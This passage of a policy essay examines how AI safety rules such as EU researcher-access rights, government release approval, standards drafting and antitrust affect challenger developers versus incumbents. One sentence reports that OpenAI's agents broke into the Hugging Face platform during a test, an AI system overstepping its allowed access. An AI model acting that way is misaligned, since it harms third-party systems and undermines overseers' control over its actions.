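A right of access does not guarantee good data. Stravato Emes cites studies in which platforms' research interfaces left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. An AI developer could create the same problem by giving researchers a model with different filters or settings from the one its customers use.

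### What would have to change for AI models

Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first chatbot under these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Vermeulen and Lemoine think researchers could use the rules to study how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources. However, the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, and it is uncertain how far it covers conversations without web search.

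The number of public users is the wrong trigger for catastrophic risk, because a model used only by its developer's staff has none and may still be the most capable in existence. An AI version of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act would need a threshold based on compute, spending or revenue, like those in frontier AI laws. It would also have to name catastrophic risks explicitly. The Act's list of risks includes public security and public health, which might cover help with a biological weapon, but a researcher would have to argue the point with a coordinator used to questions about elections and illegal content.

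Researchers would also need more than a file of past data, such as the posts a platform can hand over, because a model's most important behaviour may appear only when someone runs a new experiment. The right would have to cover querying, fine-tuning and inspecting a model, and the developer would have to keep that version available so that others could repeat the work. It is unclear whether even Article 40(12) allows automated questioning of ChatGPT, because an answer that the model has not yet generated is hard to describe as "publicly accessible" data. If the Commission extended its reasoning about X to such questioning, Europe would have a partial legal safe harbour against restrictive terms of service.

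The procedure would have to be faster too. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, four times the minimum that the code of practice recommends for a whole evaluation. By the time a coordinator approved a request, the developer might have replaced the model. Regulators could vet a research group once, perhaps for two years, and then review only the security and relevance of each project. Moving AI requests to a specialist body such as the Commission's AI Office would also prevent a second queue at Ireland's coordinator, which handles most of the large platforms.

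### Researchers, rivals and safety evidence

Restricted access helps incumbents because they hold most of the evidence about their own models. They can publish favourable tests, choose friendly evaluators and call a challenger's product dangerous without anyone being able to make a fair comparison. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of getting into its access programme. Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to examine. Researchers had concentrated on Meta's Llama models partly because they could download and test them without risking the loss of an account. More scrutiny uncovers more flaws, so an open model can look less safe than a closed one that few outsiders have examined properly.

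Equal access would let a challenger use independent results to show that its model is as safe as an incumbent's, which should help it persuade customers who do not trust its own tests. But a competitor could pay for a hostile study, or send a friendly academic to collect trade secrets. The danger depends on the level of access. With black-box access, a rival learns little more than it could by opening an account, unless the researcher may send enough prompts to train a copy on the answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Details of how a company selects its training data may be the most valuable, since a rival could apply them without copying any files.

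Conflict-of-interest rules are the first defence, and Article 40 already requires commercial independence and disclosure of funding. Applying the independence requirement strictly to AI could disqualify much of the field, because developers give academics free computing credits and hire them as consultants. But disclosure alone is too weak when the applicant works for a direct competitor. A workable rule might bar anyone who has done paid work for, or held a financial stake in, the developer or its rivals within the past two years, but allow computing credits that a neutral body allocates. The regulator should judge these conflicts, because a developer could use them as a pretext to exclude its critics.

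Casper and colleagues describe a remote arrangement that lets researchers run almost any test on a model without being able to copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries use. These measures make files harder to copy, but researchers, like auditors, can still remember a training method they have seen. If the reading room is at the developer's offices, the company can also see which documents interest its critics. A university or public body could run the facility instead, much as the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Reviewers could then check results without the data leaving the building.

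Equal terms still favor applicants with more resources. Researchers outside the EU can apply under Article 40, but a rich university can more easily find the lawyers and security specialists that Goanta and Iamnitchi recommend. Standard contracts and a shared secure facility would help a small institution more than a formal right to apply. Research groups outside universities would also need a route to access, because much of the expertise in testing dangerous capabilities is in non-profits.

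The cost of hosting researchers is largely fixed, so it burdens smaller developers more. This is a good reason to require deep access only from large frontier developers. A legal safe harbour limits a company's ability to sue its critics but otherwise costs it almost nothing, so legislators could apply it to developers of every size.

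## Release approval that does not shut out new developers

Audits and outside research produce evidence about a model, but under the state laws the developer still decides when to release it. Release approval gives that decision to the government. Waiting for approval delays a release, so challengers have more reason to fear this rule than any other safety rule.

### An approval procedure from trigger to appeal

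*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a procedure that mostly follows how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The appeal at the end of this list comes from ordinary American administrative law.

1. **Trigger:** A developer plans to train a model with more compute than a set threshold.
2. **Submission:** Before training, it applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
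3. **Testing:** During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. It runs them when training ends.
4. **Decision:** The regulator verifies the results and checks them against the list.
5. **Conditions:** If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue after release.
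6. **Appeal:** A developer that is refused can ask a court to review the decision.

Because the developer and the agency prepare the requirements and the test plan together, they can fit the tests to the model. But a developer with experienced lawyers and a long relationship with the agency will probably negotiate better terms, and two similar models could face different requirements.

*Certified Safe* lists five main challenges, including the burden on innovation and the risk that a compute threshold will catch harmless models. It recommends that agencies and researchers work on both problems before an approval law takes effect. It also recommends that the regulator secure its information and personnel, partly to protect competition. An agency that authorises every large training run would know every developer's plans, and an official who left to work for an incumbent could take that knowledge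 with them.

The paper cites the FAA's safety record, which included only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and the time the paper was written. But in January 2025 a collision near Washington killed 67 people. The FAA had also certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and two of the aircraft later crashed abroad, killing 346 people. Approval offers little protection if the regulator lacks the staff to check an applicant's evidence itself.

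### What Washington ordered and requested in 2026

The federal government has no such procedure. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary review instead. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

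Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market. The order's disclaimer about licensing applies only to the section that contains it, so it leaves those controls intact. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. It said that the directive gave no specific details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

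The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it, so most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), citing a letter from the Commerce Secretary, reported that the department dropped the licence requirement on June 30, after 18 days.

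OpenAI first released GPT‑5.6 Sol to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though it was not under an order. The company confirmed this in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and objected to making the arrangement the long-term default. It described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but refusing would have been a considerable risk because the Commerce Department had withdrawn a competitor's models two weeks earlier. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The department's testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, as Quartz (2026) reported after the launch.

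OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). Yet Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with officials (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Officials published no criteria for either restriction. ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

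The administration completed its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, described in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), but these are not criteria for release.

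Since then the administration has focused on the voluntary accord of September 29. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board review of their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Commerce Department could still try export controls again.

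### A six-month wait for two companies

Suppose a challenger spends $25 million a month, has $200 million in the bank, and expects its only model to earn $20 million a month. An incumbent already earns $2 billion a month and expects a new model to add $100 million. Both wait six months for approval.

| | Challenger | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue over six months | $120 million | $12.6 billion |
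| Revenue lost | $120 million | $600 million |
| Share lost | 100% | 4.8% |

The incumbent loses five times as much money as the challenger but still takes in $12 billion. The challenger spends $150 million while it waits and has $50 million left, enough for two months. With a prompt release, it would have had $170 million. These figures assume full sales from the first day, so they overstate what a new company would lose at first. But if competitors overtake the model 18 months after it is ready, the wait uses up a third of the time in which it could have sold well.

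A wait before training would cost even more. A challenger that has rented 30,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay about $43 million for each month of waiting, unless it could postpone the contract. An incumbent could use its idle chips to serve existing customers.

Fees and tests are cheap compared with delays. A $2 million application fee equals three days of the challenger's expected sales. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attempts to defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an abandoned draft of the June order asked for 90 days of early access instead of 30. If reviews delayed launches by the full period, the reduction from 90 days to 30 would save the challenger $40 million.

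### Why a government might accept the delay

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* cites this case because the deaths led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug could be sold. A law like California's SB 53 holds companies to the checks they have promised, so the seller would have complied if it had promised only those three.

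Requiring approval can also prevent a release that nobody could undo. Regulators could not collect every copy of an open-weight model the way inspectors could collect the remaining bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

The comparison with medicine is limited because chemists already knew how to test for poison, whereas *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments as one of the main obstacles to approving AI models. A regulator could reasonably refuse a model that gives expert help with a pathogen, but it cannot yet certify that a model is safe in general. Approval at release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside a laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test in July. *Certified Safe* addresses this by starting its procedure before training, but this also delays challengers at an earlier stage.

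### Protections that a statute could give entrants

Publishing the criteria would help a challenger before it spends anything on training. Under the June order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered but cannot work out the answer beforehand. Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them, but that does not justify hiding how much capability is too much or how officials choose trusted partners. Anthropic says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch. Commerce restricted the model anyway, so a challenger could not have known how much testing would be enough.

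The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that the models be assessed by federally funded research centres, because these do not depend on developers for money, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, so this protection disadvantages challengers unless the statute also limits the total wait.

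The June order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no time limit on the trusted-partner stage that follows. A statutory deadline must also specify what happens if officials miss it. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new medicine if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who kept thalidomide off the American market, repeatedly found its application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She was right about the drug, but a deadline that officials can restart gives applicants little certainty. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required FDA approval before sale.

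If the agency misses its deadline for reviewing an AI model, the developer could be allowed to release it provisionally, unless officials had identified a specific danger in writing. Automatic approval would be reckless if tests had found that the model could help with biological weapons, but if a missed deadline meant refusal, a slow agency could bankrupt an applicant.

Meeting deadlines also requires staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by the Associated Press in November, reported that the government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader. At $400,000 per specialist, the figure used earlier for auditors, that budget would pay for 25 people. If each review took ten people six months, they could complete five a year.

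Scaling fees to company size would be fair but would not shorten this queue. Using the fees to hire more reviewers could help more. American drug companies have funded FDA reviewers since 1992 in return for target decision dates, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI regulator would need a similar waiver and some safeguard against depending on the companies that pay the most.

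Provisional approval lets a challenger earn some revenue while testing continues. If the company in the example could make 30% of its expected sales from the second month, it would earn $30 million during the wait, more than a month's costs. GPT-5.6's limited preview worked roughly like this, but OpenAI already had customers whom officials could approve. A statute could let the developer choose its own customers, up to a set number. Open-weight developers would gain little, because they can't recall weights once they release them.

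Reasons and a right of appeal matter most when the government stops a model already on sale. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to go to court by June 15 or let Anthropic restore its models.

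The same proposal is weaker on ordinary disputes. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment stops until they resolve it, apparently without a time limit. The challenger in the example has enough money to last eight months without revenue, so a year-long appeal would be useless to it.

Equal access to government testers would let small developers find problems before they apply for approval. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements have been with major developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. They include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Any developer above the threshold should be able to book the same tests, first come, first served.

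### Discretion and political access

Critics of the current arrangement worry that, without published rules, officials will listen to the companies they know. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed its framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A company that has read the rules can prepare its tests and paperwork months before one that has not.

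Powerful people also seem to have influenced the order itself. The Washington Times reported that opposition to the draft with the 90-day window had been attributed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. That attribution is second-hand, and the shorter window helps challengers too. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks later criticised the limits on access to new models as a departure from Trump's strategy.

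The June restrictions stopped the two leading laboratories, so they do not look like a simple case of officials protecting incumbents. Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up, released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 became public. There is no evidence that officials meant to help them, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the criteria are secret. Publishing each application's date, outcome and waiting time would at least let outsiders check whether small developers wait longer than large ones.

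## Limits on large firms in writing standards and codes

Large companies can influence published rules as well as secret ones. Legislators tend to write a broad duty and leave others to work out what a developer must do to meet it. The largest companies can put more staff, money and knowledge into that work than anyone else.

### How a duty becomes a test

An inspector cannot check whether a company has "managed the risk". Suppose a law requires developers to manage the risk that a model will help a beginner make a biological weapon. Somebody then has to make five further decisions:

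1. **Risk:** which pathogens count, and how much more help than a search engine is too much.
2. **Test:** a set of exam questions, or a trial in which beginners attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model.
3. **Pass mark:** the result that counts as safe enough.
4. **Response:** what the developer must do if the model fails.
5. **Evidence:** which records it must keep, and who may see them.

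These decisions affect developers' costs. Suppose that the exam questions cost $20,000 to run and that a trial costs $5,000 for each of 100 beginners, or $500,000. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue that releases four models a year would pay $80,000 (0.4% of revenue) for the questions or $2 million (10%) for the trials. An incumbent that already runs such trials would lose nothing if they became compulsory. An incumbent whose models do badly in trials would prefer the questions and a generous pass mark. Whoever makes these decisions can therefore keep challengers out or let dangerous models through without changing the statute.

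A standard can have this power even if it is officially voluntary. A developer that does not follow the EU's code of practice must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which may take more time and effort, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. A challenger with a small legal team will therefore probably follow the code, regardless of who wrote it.

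### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical risk mitigation, and the other experts included the law professor Alexander Peukert and the AI governance specialist Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 participants could comment. The European Commission reported that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

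Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission justified these workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to such companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the process with the German group LobbyControl. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, the observatory reports that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited.

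Participants other than the developers had less opportunity to speak. The European Commission had promised that participants could comment during meetings and would receive minutes of the developers' workshops. Participants said they had to submit questions beforehand, could not unmute themselves and never received the minutes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

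The developers complained too. Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed them, and IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* put their share at about 4% of stakeholders. Both sides' figures can be right, since a small group with its own meetings may have more influence than a large one that votes on questions in a crowded video call. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of separate workshops.

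The campaigners relied on interviews, several of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers. Their best evidence of influence is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The same draft replaced required copyright checks on other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. These changes matched what the companies had asked for, but that does not prove that their papers caused them. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules at the time, and the Commission had promised not to add to companies' burdens.

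There is less evidence that lobbying weakened the provisions on catastrophic risk. The third draft contained 16 commitments for developers of systemic-risk models and the final code has ten, but the chairs could have reduced the number by merging commitments. A non-profit representative told the campaigners that companies had resisted outside evaluation far less than they had resisted the copyright rules. The final code still calls for outside evaluators, with the exceptions described earlier.

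The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The third contractor, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Google and Meta as paying members. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments for the drafters. There is no evidence that any consultant distorted a summary, though summaries can leave things out. A professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically conflicts of interest.

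Critics disagreed about whether access was the main problem. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access to the final negotiations.

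The Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, approved the code in August 2025. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The right to refuse gave companies bargaining power unrelated to technical knowledge. The chairs needed them to sign, because a code that the leading developers ignored would have achieved little.

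### Who writes Europe's harmonised standards

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards instead of a code for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and the courts. A company that follows these technical documents is legally presumed to comply with the Act once the Commission has approved and cited them. The standards are the best-documented case of companies helping to write AI rules with legal effect, although they are not frontier safety rules.

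Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee called JTC 21. The committee does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) compiled one by searching LinkedIn and other public sources. It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
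| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 55% of the 143 experts listed. The list is incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing 57 worked for companies or consultancies, to 68%, if all of them did. The list may overrepresent consultants, who have a commercial reason to mention the committee online that civil servants lack, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect such a bias.

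The European Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share. In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, it acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited an internal questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or whether the "independent" experts included consultants with corporate clients.

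The very largest companies did not have a majority by either count. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google had at least 11 current employees among the 143, or about 8%. But national standards bodies hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can gain influence by joining several of them. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same position and then realising they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position its national committee has agreed.

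Even fewer people write the text. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five do the writing. Participants can also start from international standards, which companies influence even more. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and large American companies wanted Europe to use it for the AI Act's quality-management rules. The Commission rejected the standard because it deals with risks to the organisation, not the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act covers. Public oversight worked in this case, but the dispute delayed the European standard by more than a year.

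Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the standards, but they offered no proof. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That December, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described a new timetable with strict time limits for resolving comments. The standards were still going to miss the original August 2026 deadline, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Delay leaves small companies unsure how to comply, but shorter comment periods favour companies with full-time standards staff. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

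### American companies as authors

American frontier laws give companies a more direct role, since each large developer writes its own framework. The Frontier Model Forum is a likely source of the "industry-consensus best practices" mentioned in SB 53. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on tests, risk thresholds and safety frameworks. These reports have no legal force of their own, but a court or auditor looking for a consensus might rely on them. The Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models, so a challenger still trying to reach the frontier has no say in its reports.

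A government testing body could provide an alternative, but it also depends on the companies. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that testers need access to the models, up-to-date methods and experienced staff, and the laboratories have most of all three. Hiring from the laboratories solves part of the problem but creates conflicts of interest, since officials may judge a former employer or hope to return to it.

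Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, annotates the blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The federal testing centre would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The centre would also work with developers, academics and security agencies on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development.

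OpenAI writes that democratic governments must make the rules, and it names contributors besides companies. Khan is concerned about the measurements, because whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. If companies supply the data and help design the tests, she argues, even a neutral statute becomes "in effect, an industry regime". She recommends that the centre publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision on their content. She also notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which create continuing compliance costs for companies that sell AI products.

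The blueprint promises to protect start-ups but does not set the threshold or say who will pay for compliance, so its effect on challengers is impossible to calculate. Its release deadline would depend on the centre's funding. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. With its present $10 million, the centre could complete only a handful of reviews a year, and many models would be released untested.

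In September OpenAI also called for US-led standards. If other countries adopted them, any influence companies had over the American testing centre would extend abroad, much as international standards have shaped the drafts in Europe. But incumbents do not all want the same thing. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

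Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the regulator to write the minimum standards. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Companies would contribute evidence but would not write the standards. The regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle, using companies' published commitments, independent research, the testing centre's analysis and inspection results. A review could change the technical requirements but never reduce the level of protection.

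The proposal would prevent companies from weakening their own commitments, but it could help incumbents raise rivals' costs. If one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require more of everyone in the next cycle. Suppose an incumbent with $20 billion in annual revenue builds a monitoring system that costs $30 million a year to run, and the regulator makes that system compulsory. The expense is 0.15% of the incumbent's revenue, but it equals 30% of the training budget of a challenger that spends $100 million a year on training. The regulator could avoid much of this disparity by requiring the same level of protection and accepting any cheaper method that achieves it.

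### What incumbents know

Incumbents argue that they should help write the rules because they know most about frontier systems. IAPP warns that a code written without enough input from developers may not work in practice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that developers have the deepest technical expertise. The Commission has refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups to JTC 21, saying they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

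The argument from expertise is convincing on technical questions. A developer knows which tests catch real problems, how easily users can bypass a filter and how long a safeguard takes to build. But it has no special authority to decide how many deaths a society should risk or how much a competitor should have to spend. ISO/IEC 42001 had an experienced industry editor but still defined risk in a way that did not fit the law. Challengers also have relevant expertise. They may know that a cheaper test would work equally well for a small developer, which incumbents have no reason to volunteer.

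Some private meetings are justified because a company cannot describe a weakness in an unreleased model in front of its rivals and 1,000 other people. But the drafters could publish a summary of who asked for which change, without the sensitive details. They could also hold equally long meetings with small developers and civil society before the text is nearly final.

### Rules for the people who draft

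A cap on votes would give each company a single vote, shared with its subsidiaries and the consultants it pays. This would stop a company from getting seven votes by sending seven experts who share a manager, as long as everyone has to disclose their employer and clients. It would do little to limit a company's influence over drafting, because standards committees mostly work by consensus and the few people who write the draft shape it long before anyone votes.

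Balanced membership rules limit the share of seats any one interest can hold. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, uses one-third as its benchmark for committees on safety standards. Of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory identified in JTC 21, 78 came from corporations and consultancies. Reducing their share to one-third without removing anyone would require 91 more members from elsewhere. How the rules define the categories matters as much as the cap. If "industry" is one category, a start-up and Microsoft compete for the same seats, and Microsoft has more people to send. A balance rule for frontier AI should therefore separate leading developers, smaller developers and business customers.

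Adding seats does little for people who cannot afford to fill them. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in all areas of standard-setting. If each of the 91 extra members needed €50,000 a year for time and travel, the total would be about €4.6 million a year. Funding seems to help, since Small Business Standards, one of the four, leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the risk-management and quality-management standards. However, none of the four can vote on the final text, regardless of funding.

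Disclosing authorship would be less burdensome. A committee could publish its members' employers and clients, and record who proposed each important passage. The public learned that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording only because campaigners obtained their lobbying papers. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants in revealing one another's identities, and the Commission said that the committee's platform does not show members' employers. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In April 2026, the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* said that important transparency issues remained. The inquiry was still open in late June.

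When a government drafts the rules, the final decision belongs to someone who does not sell the product. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, and the experts quoted by the University of Birmingham want it to do so through an open public process. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain their decision. But companies can lobby officials as well as committees. Independent academics wrote the EU's code under the supervision of a public body, and campaigners still complained of corporate influence. Government drafting works best with disclosure, because outsiders can then compare what companies asked for with what they got.

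Free access to standards helps people check them. Standards bodies usually sell their documents, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Commission argues that this does not extend to drafts or minutes. Anyone who can train a frontier model can easily afford to buy a standard, so free access would do little for challengers at the frontier. It matters more to researchers, journalists and small companies that build on other firms' models, and they would benefit most from seeing drafts while they can still change them.

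### Liability for abusing a standard

American antitrust law offers a remedy when a company uses a private standards body against a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's version, which included a time delay, had begun to win customers from the dominant seller, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive who was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on boiler standards helped draft a question to the society about such delays, and the subcommittee's chairman prepared the official answer. The answer implied that the delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

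The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The volunteers had appeared to act with its authority, and the Court wanted to give standards bodies a reason to prevent such abuse. If the Frontier Model Forum let a member's employee issue an official opinion that a challenger's safeguard was inadequate, it could face a similar claim.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), Indian Head had proposed that the National Electrical Code allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. An expert panel of the association responsible for the code approved the proposal. Steel producers then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as planned, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. A balanced expert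 panel therefore offers little protection if anyone who pays a fee can vote on the final decision.

Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence government, since many states and cities adopted the code as law. Antitrust law generally protects such efforts, even by companies that hope to harm a competitor. The Court refused the protection because companies with a financial interest had taken part in a private body's decision, and the resulting standard had harmed Indian Head in the market even apart from its adoption into law. It did not matter that Allied Tube had followed the association's rules.

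Hydrolevel won in the Supreme Court 11 years after the society's letter, and Indian Head won eight years after the vote. A challenger with eight months of cash could not wait that long. A 2004 law also weakened the deterrent for standards bodies by letting them, but not their members, avoid triple damages if they notify the government of their work.

Under the two cases, a company that packs a private committee can face antitrust liability, but one that persuades an agency to write a standard that hurts its rivals is usually protected. If Congress moved the drafting of AI standards into the federal testing centre, it would remove much of this antitrust check, so the centre would need strict conflict-of-interest and disclosure rules of its own.

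## When rival laboratories may agree on safety measures

A laboratory that signs a safety agreement with its rivals can face an antitrust claim even if it acts in good faith. Competition law judges such agreements mainly by their effect on the market and gives little weight to the signatories' motives. A laboratory's lawyers therefore need to know which safety measures they can discuss with competitors without risking a lawsuit.

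### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only when two or more companies agree, so a laboratory that decides alone to withhold a model does not violate it, even if customers want to buy the model.

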